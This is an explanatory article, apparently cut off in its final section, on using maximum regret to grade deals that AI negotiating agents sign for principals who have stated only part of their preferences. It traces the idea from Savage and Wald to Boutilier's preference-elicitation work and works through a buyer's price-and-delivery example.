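# Maximum regret as a score for deals negotiated by AI delegates when the principal's preferences are incomplete

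## How can a deal be judged when the principal has said only part of what they want?

Maximum regret is a score for a choice that someone makes for another party while knowing only some of that party's preferences. For each set of preferences consistent with what the party has said, regret is how much worse the choice is than the best available alternative. Maximum regret is the largest of these losses. Decision theorists use it to choose among options, but it can also grade a choice already made, such as a deal that an AI agent has negotiated and signed for its user.

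Negotiation by AI agents is spreading. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) lists procurement, contracting and sales among the tasks for which organisations increasingly use large language models, and *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes users who hand over a refund dispute, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) identifies whether such agents can represent people faithfully as a central question of trust. For a firm considering delegating its procurement contracts, the first question in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is how much value the agent captures. That question has a clear answer only if somebody can state what each possible contract is worth to the firm.

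The *principal* is the person or organisation the deal is for. The *delegate* is the AI agent that negotiates for the principal. (Lawyers would say "agent", but in AI that word covers almost any program that acts.) The *counterpart* is the other party, which may be a person, a company or another AI agent.

An *issue* is a single matter the parties must settle, such as the price or the delivery date. In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020), an issue can be numerical or categorical, and the possible outcomes are all the combinations of one value per issue. A *deal* is one such combination, so five possible prices and four possible delivery dates make twenty possible deals. If talks fail, the principal falls back on the *no-deal option*, which might be another supplier's offer, the old contract, or nothing at all. The delegate should refuse any deal worth less to the principal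 than this option. In a tenth of Liu's test scenarios, no agreement is possible within the principal's limits, and walking away is the only right result.

A deal should be at least as good for the principal as no deal, but a delegate can exceed that minimum and still do poorly. Some of the reasons also apply to human representatives. Harvard's Program on Negotiation explains in *principal agent theory* that agents may have different preferences, incentives, or information from their principals. Missing information is enough to cause this problem, since even a perfectly loyal delegate may sign the wrong deal if it does not know how much extra its principal would pay for earlier delivery.

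### Putting one number on a deal

To compare deals that differ on several issues at once, an evaluator needs a common scale. A *utility function* supplies one by assigning a number to every deal, with higher numbers for deals the principal likes better. The usual kind in negotiation research is *additive*. Each issue gets a score, each score gets a weight, and the utility of the deal is the weighted sum. With two issues, price and delivery, and weights that add up to 1, a single number w fixes both weights:

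utility = w × (price score) + (1 − w) × (delivery score)

A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, last updated in May 2024, explains where such numbers come from. The best option under consideration gets 100 on each criterion, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between. Analysts then set the weights, which the guide warns them not to base on importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but safety should carry little weight if all the cars on their list are about equally safe. A weight therefore expresses how much going from 0 to 100 on one issue matters compared with going from 0 to 100 on another, so "price is 60% of it" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes which prices count as 0 and as 100.

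The weighted sum is a simplification. Most models in automated negotiation rely on it, according to *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), which studies negotiations where the value of one issue depends on another. For example, a late delivery may do a buyer little harm if a low price leaves money to rent a machine in the meantime, but a lot of harm otherwise. No fixed weight on delivery can express both. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use a more general form that adds up scores for small groups of issues and includes the simple weighted sum as a special case. The simple sum is still enough to show the problem of missing preferences.

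An evaluator grading a signed deal needs numbers that show how strongly the principal prefers one deal to another, because the signed deal may not be the best one. Boutilier and colleagues grant that a complete ranking is enough to pick the best option. But they argue that when a choice may fall short of the best, nobody can tell how good it is without some information about strength of preference.

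### What principals leave unsaid

A deal can be scored by arithmetic if the weights are known, but principals seldom give exact weights. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, users may lack the ability or patience to supply full information. Full information is also often unnecessary, since a small part of it can be enough to find a good option. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues similarly expected that automated negotiators would have to make deals with limited information and decide which further questions were worth asking the user. They also doubted that questions always uncover a stable answer, because people's preferences between two outcomes can reverse depending on whether they see them as gains or losses.

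An instruction as brief as "Buy me headphones", the example in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), doesn't give a shopping agent enough context to shop intelligently. According to *iPrefBench* (2026), an agent that silently fills the gaps may depart from what the user intended, but asking about things it could have inferred from the user's history defeats the purpose of delegating.

A principal's preferences can be incomplete because they have stated only part of a settled view, or because they have no settled view to state. Philosophers and economists usually reserve the term "incomplete preferences" for the second case. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call a preference complete when a person can always say which of two options is better, or that they are equal. When a person can't compare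 two options, forcing a choice does harm, because they may pick at random, pick differently the next time, and so look irrational to a machine that learns from their choices. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes both withheld preferences and preferences that have not yet formed when the conversation starts.

### A buyer, four deals and a range of weights

Suppose a buyer's delegate negotiates with a seller over price and delivery. Each issue is scored from 0 to 100 from the buyer's point of view, so a high price score means a low price. The buyer agrees that the two scores combine as a weighted sum, but has said only that price carries between 40% and 80% of the total weight, so its weight w is between 0.4 and 0.8.

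The delegate signed deal A, which scores 60 on price and 60 on delivery. Deal B is much cheaper and slower (90 and 30), and deal C is more expensive and faster (45 and 75). The no-deal option, N, is a known offer from another supplier (55 and 55) that the buyer could take if the talks failed. The example assumes that the delegate could have got B or C instead of A, which someone would have to establish in a real negotiation.

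| Deal | Price score | Delivery score | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the signed deal) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 30 | 54 | 78 |
| C | 45 | 75 | 63 | 51 |
| N (no deal with this seller) | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

For B at w = 0.4, the sum is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54. The other entries are calculated the same way. A and N have the same utility in both columns because their two scores are equal, and any weighted average of 60 and 60 is 60.

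The buyer does best with C if price carries 40% of the weight, so that delivery matters a good deal, and with B, by a wide margin, if price carries 80%. Each of these deals ranks last at the other end of the range, below even the outside offer N, so a buyer at that end would rather make no deal with this seller than accept it.

Between the ends, the utilities change linearly with w. B is worth 30 + 60w and C is worth 75 − 30w. At w = 0.5, all three deals are worth 60. C is best when w is lower and B is best when w is higher, with A second in both cases. So the delegate signed a deal, A, that is always better than walking away but never the single best. We cannot tell from the table whether the delegate was sensibly cautious or failed to find out what the buyer wanted.

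### The trouble with assuming one utility function

Most methods of scoring a deal start by assuming a value for the missing weight. Suppose three evaluators look at deal A. The first gives price and delivery equal weight, a common default, and finds that A ties for the best deal available. The second uses the middle of the buyer's range, w = 0.6, where A is worth 60, B 66 and C 57, and concludes that the delegate should have pushed harder on price. The third uses w = 0.4 and concludes that the delegate should have pushed harder on delivery. All three weights are consistent with what the buyer said, so the evaluators disagree only because each assumed a different one.

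The British guide contains a milder case with four criteria. One option leads another by 85 points to 78.5. When the weight on the second criterion rises from 50% to 60%, and the weights on two others fall to compensate, the other option leads by 83 to 82.5. The guide advises testing how far the ranking holds under different weights and, if it does not hold, going back to the stakeholders for further discussion. That works for a committee that has not yet decided, but a delegate's deal is already signed by the time anyone grades it, and the principal may still be unable to name a weight.

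A more careful evaluator might estimate the weight from whatever the principal has said, much as some negotiating agents already do. In *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020), the agent receives a partial ranking of possible deals and looks for a utility function whose ranking matches it as closely as possible. This is a reasonable way to get an agent to act, but an estimate can fit closely and still be wrong. Suppose the buyer in the example had said only that A is better than N. Every weight from 0 to 1 agrees with that statement, so estimates of 0.4 and 0.8 fit it equally well, yet they favour opposite deals. An evaluator that borrowed the delegate's own estimate would also repeat the delegate's mistakes. If the delegate wrongly took w to be 0.5 and signed A in good faith, an evaluator using the same 0.5 would find nothing wrong with the deal.

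Treating a wish as a limit also adds to what the principal said. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), language models play the principals. They are instructed never to turn a soft target into a strict constraint and to assess the exact proposal by the preferences supplied, along with any alternative or no-deal outcome. The same instructions suit an evaluator. For example, the buyer who puts between 40% and 80% of the weight on price has not ruled out any price or delivery date.

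Researchers who build artificial tests can avoid this problem because they write the principal's utility function themselves. For example, in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a private weighted sum determines each agent's preferences and its reservation value, the lowest utility at which it would still agree. A real buyer who has said "somewhere between 40% and 80%" has not provided such a function.

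### The score in words

Maximum regret uses the whole range of possible weights instead of assuming a single utility function. At each weight between 0.4 and 0.8, A's shortfall is how much more utility the buyer would have got from the best of the four deals. A's maximum regret is the largest shortfall anywhere in the range. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero would mean that no weight the buyer has left open makes any other deal better than A. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same quantity through an adversary who chooses the user's utility function to make the decision look as bad as possible, but who must choose one consistent with what is known about the user's preferences.

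The meaning of the score depends on why the buyer's preferences are incomplete. If the buyer has a true weight but hasn't stated it, that weight lies somewhere in the range, so the buyer's actual loss from A cannot exceed the score. If the buyer has never decided how to trade price against delivery, there is no true weight and so no actual loss to bound. The score is still the largest loss from A under any trade-off the buyer has left open, but this is less informative.

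## How did a rule for choosing become a score for a choice already made?

Maximum regret began in statistics, as part of a rule for acting when some facts are unknown. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald treated statistical problems as decisions in which a statistician accepts a hypothesis, rejects it or pays for another observation, and mistakes cause losses. Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book on the subject in 1951. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how Savage used the review to restate the theory so that it covered any decision, starting with whether to carry an umbrella.

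In Savage's version, a person chooses one act from several without knowing the *state of the world*, meaning the facts that decide how each act turns out, such as whether it will rain. If I(a, s) is the income from act a in state s, the loss from that act is

L(a, s) = (max over a′ of I(a′, s)) − I(a, s)

An act's loss in a given state is the most that any act could have earned in that state, minus what that act earned. Under Savage's *minimax rule*, the person picks the act whose largest loss across all states is smallest.

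In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) treats the loss as a measure, in units of income, of the error the person has made. Some of his contemporaries called it "regret", but he found the word "charged with emotion" and thought it wrongly suggested that the person must find out about the loss. The buyer whose delegate signed deal A, for example, may never learn that deal B was possible.

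Wald had stated his rule in terms of income alone, so a person picks the act with the highest worst-case income. Savage thought this untenable and gave the example of a ladder that might be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit, whatever its condition. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and costs 10, through injury, if it is defective. The worst income is −1 from replacing the ladder and −10 from using it, so a person following Wald's rule replaces it. They would do the same after any number of tests had found the ladder sound, because any policy of sometimes using it has a worst case below −1.

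Using losses gives a more sensible result. Replacing a sound ladder loses 2 compared with using it, and using a defective one loses 9 compared with replacing it. Suppose a free test is wrong one time in ten. Following the test gives an expected loss of at most 0.9, whether the ladder is sound or defective, while replacing the ladder regardless could lose 2. Following the test is therefore the better choice under Savage's version.

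Savage wrote that a categorical defence of his own rule was out of the question. In the 1951 review, as Giocoli reports, he argued that an individual doesn't need the rule, since an individual always has some idea of how likely the states are. A group may need it, because its members disagree about the probabilities and nobody can say whose opinion should count. Minimising the largest loss then ensures that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". By 1961 he had given up on the rule as a foundation for statistics and was calling the minimax theory an acknowledged failure.

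### From unknown facts to unknown preferences

Savage's decision maker knows what they want but is uncertain about the facts. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) considers a system that chooses for a user when the results of each option are known but how much the user values them is not. One of its examples is a choice between medical treatments when the probability of each outcome is known. Wang and Boutilier kept Savage's loss but replaced his possible states of the world with possible utility functions. As far as they could tell, decision analysts had not applied the rule to uncertain utilities before, although their own work followed a 2001 paper by Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Ronen Brafman.

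The change also settled what "regret" refers to. Some economists had used the word for a real feeling, to explain why people depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Boutilier and colleagues instead define regret by the system's uncertainty about the user's utility function, as the size of the error the system could be making about the user. The maximum regret of deal A would be the same whether the buyer was delighted with it or furious about it, provided the buyer had said the same things about price and delivery.

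One could instead assign probabilities to the possible utility functions and use averages. Boutilier and colleagues accept this where the probabilities are available, but they argue that reasonable ones are very hard to come up with for a wide range of users, whereas bounds such as "between 40% and 80%" are much easier to obtain and keep up to date. They also mention complaints from procurement clients, who don't want to "leave money on the table" even if the odds of doing so are low. These clients want a guaranteed limit on what they could have saved, which an average doesn't provide.

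Savage's point about individuals still applies to some extent, since an evaluator will usually have a hunch about the buyer's true weight. But evaluators with different hunches, like the three who each assumed a different weight for deal A, resemble the groups for which Savage thought the rule was useful.

### The rule and the score in formulas

Let x be the deal being evaluated and y an alternative to it. The *consistent set* U contains every utility function that fits what the principal has said. The *menu* Y is the set of alternatives the evaluator compares with x, including x itself. For the buyer, U contains one utility function for each weight from 0.4 to 0.8, and Y contains A, B, C and N.

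The *pairwise regret* of x against y is the most that any utility function in U loses by having x instead of y:

PR(x, y) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)]

It is negative when x is better than y under every function in U. The *maximum regret* of x is its largest pairwise regret over the menu:

MR(x) = max over y in Y of PR(x, y)

The order of the two maximisations makes no difference, so the same quantity is also

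MR(x) = max over u in U of [(max over y in Y of u(y)) − u(x)]

The expression in square brackets is Savage's loss, with a utility function u in place of a state s. The alternative and the utility function that maximize this loss are together called the *witness*. They show which deal the principal might have preferred to x, and which preferences would make the loss that large.

Savage measured every loss in units of one person's income, so he could compare losses across states. Losses under different utility functions are comparable only if the functions share a common scale. In the buyer's example, that scale comes from the scores of 0 to 100 and the weights that add up to 1.

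The *minimax regret* of the menu is the lowest maximum regret that any deal in it achieves:

MMR = min over x in Y of MR(x)

Someone following the rule calculates the maximum regret, MR(x), for every deal x and chooses a deal with the lowest value. An evaluator calculates MR(x) only for the deal the delegate has already signed, and that value is the deal's score.

In a small example by Boutilier and colleagues, five options have maximum regrets of 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15. The rule selects the option with the smallest, 7. It does not use the other four numbers any further, but each would be the score of a system that had chosen the corresponding option. Economists sometimes describe maximum regret as a measurement in this way. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call an action's maximum regret its "maximum distance from optimality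 across states".

The minimum is still useful for comparison, because every deal in a menu may have a high maximum regret if the principal has said very little. The *excess regret* of a deal, MR(x) − MMR, is how much worse it scores than the best-scoring deal in the menu.

### The buyer's four deals

B is worth 30 + 60w to the buyer and A is worth 60, so B's advantage over A is 60w − 30, which reaches its maximum of 18 at w = 0.8. C's advantage over A is 15 − 30w, which reaches its maximum of 3 at w = 0.4. N is always 5 points worse than A. The maximum regret of A is therefore 18, and the witness is deal B with a weight of 0.8 on price. The same calculation for the other deals gives this table, where each row shows one deal's pairwise regret against each alternative.

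| Deal | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against N | Maximum regret | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (signed) | 0 | 18 | 3 | −5 | 18 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 18 |
| N | 5 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 23 | 14 |

The minimax regret is 9, and B achieves it. The delegate could have signed B, which has half the maximum regret of the deal it signed.

A ranks first under Wald's version of the rule because its lowest possible utility is 60, compared with 54 for B, 51 for C and 55 for N. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse Wald's rule with minimax regret, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. Wald's rule considers only the worst result of each action, while minimax regret compares each result with the best that was achievable in the same circumstances.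 A delegate that signed A to secure a decent result under any weight would have succeeded, but might have given up 18 points.

Only A has a negative pairwise regret in the column for N, so only A is certain to be better than no deal, even though B has the lowest maximum regret of the four. An evaluator who wants to know whether the delegate should have walked away therefore has to check the regret against N separately.

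Savage also allowed a person to choose between acts at random. If the buyer's delegate chose B with probability 3/4 and C otherwise, its largest expected loss would be 6.75, lower than the 9 for B alone. The minimum in the formula above covers only single deals, because a signed contract is a single deal. An evaluator who allowed random choices would get the same maximum regret for A but a higher excess regret.

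### What follows from the definition

The maximum regret of a deal is never negative, because the menu includes the deal itself, and its regret against itself is zero. The maximum is zero exactly when the deal is optimal under every utility function in U. Wang and Boutilier describe each option as having a region of utility functions for which it is best, and its maximum regret is zero when all of U lies inside that region. For A that region is the single weight 0.5, so A would score zero only if the buyer weighted price and delivery equally.

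Enlarging U or Y can't lower a deal's maximum regret, because the maximum is then taken over more functions or more alternatives. Learning more about the user shrinks U, which, as Wang and Boutilier point out, can never raise the minimax regret.

Excess regret doesn't follow this pattern. The next table uses the same four deals and changes only what the buyer has said about the weight on price.

| Weight on price | Maximum regret of A | Minimax regret | Deal that achieves it | Excess regret of A |
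|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 30 | 30 | A | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 18 | 9 | B | 9 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 18 | 0 | B | 18 |

As the buyer says more, the maximum regret of A falls from 30 to 18 and then stays there, but its excess regret rises from 0 to 18. When the buyer has said nothing about the weight, A is the best deal under the minimax rule. Once the buyer has said that price matters at least as much as delivery, B is certain to be the best deal. Maximum regret is the most the buyer could have lost, and excess regret is how much of that the delegate could have avoided by choosing another deal, given what the buyer had said.

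Maximum regret is also an upper limit on a deal's expected loss under any probability distribution over U. The expected loss is an average of the deal's losses under the different utility functions, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.8 is equally likely, the expected loss from A is about 7.1 points, well below its maximum regret of 18. No limit lower than 18 would hold for every distribution, because one of them puts all the probability on w = 0.8. An evaluator can therefore report the maximum regret to people who disagree about the probabilities, and the limit will be valid for each of them, though it may be loose.

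Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge two standard objections to the minimax rule, that its choice can depend on irrelevant alternatives and that it is too cautious. They respond to the second objection that a few well-chosen questions to the user usually reduce the regret to a low level. Once a deal is signed, further questions can make the score more accurate but can't improve the deal.

### An early score for a negotiated outcome

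By 2003, researchers at the University of Toronto and IBM were already using maximum regret to grade the outcome of a negotiation. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003; online copy dated 2012) studies a data centre where a central program, the provisioner, divides computing capacity among several workload managers. Each workload manager is a program that serves a group of customers under contracts that pay more for fast responses.

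A manager's utility is the revenue it can expect from its share of the capacity. Calculating that revenue for even one share takes a lot of computation, so the provisioner asks each manager about only a few shares. Suppose a manager reports that it would earn 40 with a tenth of the capacity and 70 with three tenths. The researchers assume that extra capacity never reduces revenue, so with two tenths the manager would earn between 40 and 70. The consistent set contains all the revenue curves that pass through the reported points and never fall as capacity increases.

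The value of an allocation is the total revenue of all the managers:

V(a, u) = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ)

Here aᵢ is the share that manager i receives and uᵢ is that manager's revenue curve. The maximum regret of an allocation is the largest amount by which another feasible allocation could exceed it in total revenue, under any curves in the consistent set. The researchers first introduce this to "measure the quality of a specific allocation", then look for the allocation that minimises it. They also use the word "witness", but only for the competing allocation, not the utility functions that go with it.

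In simulations with three and four managers, they compared ways of choosing the provisioner's questions. Asking about the parts of the revenue curves near the current best allocation or its witness worked best. This reduced minimax regret roughly exponentially with the number of questions, although more slowly with four managers than with three. The evidence is limited to sample runs from what they call preliminary experiments.

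They also proved that, in the worst case, no finite number of questions brings minimax regret below half of the largest revenue any one manager could earn. This can happen when a manager earns nothing until it has some critical amount of capacity and then earns its full revenue at once, because a limited number of questions may never locate that amount precisely.

The negotiation in the data centre is cooperative, so its score differs from one for a delegate. The managers work for the same organisation and have no reason to mislead the provisioner, and since each manager's revenue contributes to the organisation's total, it makes sense to add the revenues. A buyer and a seller have no such shared total. If the seller lowers the price by 10 and both sides value money equally, the sum of their utilities doesn't change, but the buyer's delegate has gained 10 for its principal. The score for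 a delegate therefore uses only the principal's utility. The counterpart's interests still affect the menu, because they determine which deals the counterpart would have accepted.

The timing is different too. The provisioner calculates regret before it commits to an allocation, so it can respond to a high value by asking another question.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) deals with parties whose interests conflict, but each player knows its own utility function and has only a set of possibilities for everyone else's. A player's maximum regret is the most it could lose by choosing a strategy without knowing what its opponents want. A delegate may also not know what its counterpart wants, and may miss a good deal as a result. But in the delegate's score, U describes only the principal, so this ignorance has no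 effect on U.

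## Which utility functions count as consistent, and on what scale is the loss measured?

An evaluator builds the consistent set U by turning each of the principal's statements into an inequality and keeping the utility functions that satisfy all of them. The buyer's range for the weight on price gives two inequalities, w ≥ 0.4 and w ≤ 0.8. Suppose the buyer also looks at two of the deals and says, "I would take A over B." A is worth 60 and B is worth 30 + 60w, so the statement means

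60 ≥ 30 + 60w

and w is at most 0.5. U now contains only the weights from 0.4 to 0.5. The maximum regret of A falls from 18 to 3 and that of C falls from 27 to 0, while B stays at 9.

C is now at least as good as every other deal under every remaining weight, even though the buyer never mentioned it. Anyone who prefers A to B must give delivery at least as much weight as price, and C has the fastest delivery of the four.

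These scores are only as reliable as the buyer's statements. If the buyer misjudged the comparison and their true weight is 0.7, C still scores zero, even though at that weight C is worth 54 and B is worth 72.

### Questions that produce inequalities

Some statements have to express how strong a preference is. The usual method is the *standard gamble*, in which a person compares an outcome they would get for sure with a gamble that yields the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of p. An outcome that the person likes exactly as much as the gamble therefore has a utility of p.

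Few people can name the exact p at which they are indifferent between the outcome and the gamble. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2007; online copy dated 2012) ask only whether the person prefers the outcome to a gamble with a given p, and the answer gives a bound on the outcome's utility. They also use plain comparisons, and they ask both types of question about complete deals and about parts of deals. Here are examples of all four kinds for the buyer.

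| Question | What "yes" implies |
|---|---|
| Would you take the best price with the slowest delivery over a 40% chance of the best of both and a 60% chance of the worst of both? | w ≥ 0.4 |
| Would you take the best price with the slowest delivery over the worst price with the fastest delivery? | w ≥ 0.5 |
| At a fixed price, would you take delivery in three weeks over a 55% chance of the fastest delivery and a 45% chance of the slowest? | Three-week delivery scores at least 55 |
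| At a fixed price, would you take delivery on a Saturday over delivery on the following Monday? | Saturday scores at least as high as Monday |

The question about the 40% chance gives the buyer's range a definite meaning. A deal with the best price and the slowest delivery has a utility of w on a scale from 0 to 1, so "at least 40% of the weight" means that the buyer would take that deal over the gamble. A loss of 18 points on the 0 to 100 scale is likewise as bad as an 18-point drop in the chance of getting the best possible deal instead of the worst. (The answers also reflect how much the buyer dislikes gambling, which has little to do with a contract whose terms are certain.)

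Braziunas and Boutilier prefer to ask about parts of deals when possible, because people have trouble comparing outcomes that differ on more than five or six attributes.

Questions about parts of deals matter because the scores for individual issues may also be uncertain. The example has so far assumed that A's delivery date is worth exactly 60. Suppose instead that A offers delivery in three weeks, and the buyer's answers show only that this is worth between 55 and 70. With the original range of weights, A's maximum regret rises from 18 to 19, because at w = 0.8 A may be worth only 59 while B is worth 78. B's maximum regret also rises, from 9 to 12, because at w = 0.4 A may be worth as much as 66 while B is worth 54. A vague answer about one deal can therefore raise the maximum regret of another.

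### "I can't decide" and "it has to be prompt"

A principal who compares two deals may say that they can't choose. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show how an evaluator can use that answer instead of discarding it. In their model, a person has several priorities with different weights, and the evidence for each option adds up separately. If price has weight w and favours deal B by 30 points, while delivery has weight 1 − w and favours deal A by 30 points, the weighted evidence is 30w for B and 30(1 − w) for A. The person feels conflicted when the total evidence is large but the two sides differ by less than some fraction of the total.

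If that fraction is a quarter, a value that Flanigan and Si use in some of their simulations, being torn between A and B implies

|30w − 30(1 − w)| < 0.25 × 30

so w lies between 0.375 and 0.625. Together with the buyer's original range, this leaves weights from 0.4 to 0.625. The maximum regrets are then 7.5 for A, 9 for B and 11.25 for C. The buyer's indecision has made A the deal with the lowest maximum regret. The weakness of this method is that the evaluator needs to know the fraction, which may differ from person to person.

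Flanigan and Si simulated people who could report indecision. With moderately high thresholds for a decisive answer, a program that used these reports reduced the total error in its estimated weights to below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A program that received only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise, but Flanigan and Si warn that real people might say "I can't decide" to save effort.

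A statement can also contain a word that the principal hasn't defined. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, give the example of a "safe" car, which may mean child restraints to a parent and good brakes to someone who likes driving fast. They let the definition vary along with the weights, so the maximum regret is the largest loss under any possible pairing of definition and utility function.

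Suppose the buyer says that prompt delivery is worth a bonus of 20 points. C's delivery is certainly prompt and B's and N's certainly aren't, but nobody has asked whether A's is. If A's delivery counts as prompt, A's maximum regret is 3. If it doesn't, A's maximum regret is 23, reached at w = 0.4, where C is worth 83. The score is 23 because both definitions are consistent with what the buyer said. Asking the buyer one question about what "prompt" means could lower the score by 20 points.

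### When the value of one issue depends on another

When a simple weighted sum won't do, an evaluator can use *generalised additive utility*, which adds up functions of small groups of issues. The groups may overlap:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ)

Here xⱼ is the part of deal x that belongs to group j. If all issues are in one group, this form can represent any preferences.

Suppose the buyer is purchasing a machine, and the parties must also agree on whether the seller will install it. Price and delivery form one group, as in the earlier example of the rented machine. Delivery and installation form another, because the buyer will have no time to install a machine that arrives late.

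Delivery belongs to both groups, so the numbers in each function are ambiguous. For example, a low price with late delivery might contribute 40 points in the price and delivery function, and late delivery with installation might contribute 30 points in the delivery and installation function. Adding 10 to every value for late delivery in the first function and subtracting 10 from every value for late delivery in the second changes these contributions to 50 and 20, but leaves the total for every possible deal the same. The inequality "a low price with late delivery contributes at least 45" is false before the change and true after it, although the buyer's preferences haven't changed. An evaluator who puts bounds on such numbers is therefore not describing the buyer's preferences.

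Earlier work on maximum regret with these functions, including some by Boutilier, did not address this problem. Braziunas and Boutilier solve it by tying every number to outcomes that a person can compare. The evaluator picks a reference deal, such as the buyer's old contract. To value combinations of price and delivery, the evaluator holds installation at its reference level and offers gambles between the best and worst combinations. This gives each combination a local value between 0 and 1. Combinations of delivery and installation get their local values in the same way, with price held at its reference level.

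These local values are not yet on a common scale, because a value of 1 means only that a combination is the best in its group. The best combination of delivery and installation may matter much less to the buyer than the best combination of price and delivery. For each group, the evaluator takes two complete deals, one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, keeping all other issues at their reference levels. The evaluator then finds each deal's utility using gambles between the best and worst of all possible deals. The difference between the two utilities is the group's weight, λ. This requires two utilities per group, no more than the ordinary weighted sum requires per issue.

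For the machine, with price p, delivery d and installation i, the result is

u(p, d, i) = λ₁v₁(p, d) + λ₂[v₂(d, i) − v₂(d, i₀)]

where v₁ and v₂ are the local values and i₀ is the installation arrangement in the reference deal. The subtraction prevents delivery from counting twice. (The formula leaves out a constant, which cancels in every loss.)

Braziunas and Boutilier tested their questions on simulated users, both on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes in 13 groups and on a database of 186 apartments. In the car-rental problem, every strategy except the one that used only local comparisons cut minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, including those that never asked about complete deals. But only the strategies that included questions about complete deals reduced it to zero. An evaluator who knows a principal's views on each group in detail may still not know how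 much one group matters compared with another. Braziunas and Boutilier left the effects of wording and question order for later experiments with real people.

### Statements that contradict each other

Suppose the buyer writes in one email that price carries at least 60% of the weight, and in another that they would take A over B. The first email requires w ≥ 0.6 and the second w ≤ 0.5. No weight satisfies both, so U is empty and maximum regret is undefined.

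The simplest remedy is to ask the buyer. If that is impossible, the evaluator can drop each of the conflicting statements in turn and calculate the scores that result:

| Deal | Maximum regret without "A over B" (w from 0.6 to 0.8) | Maximum regret without "at least 60%" (w from 0 to 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 45 |
| C | 27 | 0 |

Only A has a similar score whichever way the contradiction is resolved, so an evaluator can say something useful about A, but not B or C, without doing so first. An evaluator who wants a single cautious number for each can take the larger value in each row, which leaves A with the lowest maximum regret of the three.

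In other cases, the statements are sincere and the model is wrong. Suppose the buyer says they would take N over A. No weight can produce this preference, because N is worse on both price and delivery, but the buyer may trust N's supplier more. The evaluator should then add reliability as a third issue, because dropping the statement would discard a real preference.

Adding an issue doesn't always help, because people sometimes care about a whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si study preferences such as wanting nobody to receive too little over the long run. For example, if a firm wants to spread its contracts among several suppliers, its choice between two suppliers for one contract depends on who won the others. Answers based on such preferences can form a cycle, so that no assignment of scores to individual options fits them.

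A model can also fit every answer and still be badly wrong. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a person wants to divide two goods almost equally between two recipients, with a slight preference for one. When asked about each good separately, the person leans towards that recipient both times. A learning program can fit these answers perfectly by concluding that this recipient should get everything, which is close to the worst result for the person. A non-empty U shows only that the statements are compatible with the assumed form of utility.

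### Why a ranking doesn't give the size of a loss

Comparing A with B gave exact scores because the example already had numbers for price and delivery and a rule for combining them. Without these, even a complete ranking of the deals gives very little information about losses.

Suppose an evaluator knows only that the buyer ranks the deals B, A, N, C, from best to worst, and that every utility lies between 0 and 100. Utilities of 78, 60, 55 and 51 fit this ranking, and so do 61, 60, 55 and 51. The loss from choosing A instead of B is 18 in the first case and 1 in the second. It could approach 100 if the buyer's utility is near 100 for B and near 0 for the other deals. The same is true of N and C, so the maximum regret is 0 for B and 100 for every other deal. This is why Boutilier and colleagues ask for some information about strength of preference.

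### The same loss on five scales

The numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. If someone doubles all of them or adds 10 to all of them, the function describes the same preferences. The evaluator therefore has to choose the common scale that maximum regret needs, and there are at least five candidates:

- **Utility points.** The loss is the plain difference in utility, on a scale where the worst and best possible deals are worth 0 and 100 under every function.
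- **Money.** The loss is the refund that would make up for it.
- **Share of the best utility.** The evaluator divides the loss by the utility of the best deal in the menu. Database researchers call the result the *regret ratio*.
- **Share of the range.** The evaluator divides the loss by the gap between the best and worst deals in the menu.
- **Rank.** The evaluator counts how far down the list the deal comes.

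Suppose every pound is worth the same to the buyer and the price scores from 0 to 100 span £10,000, so each point is worth £100. The buyer's losses can then be expressed in money. One point on price adds w to a deal's utility, so a loss of 18 utility points at w = 0.8 is equivalent to losing 18 / 0.8 = 22.5 points on price, or £2,250.

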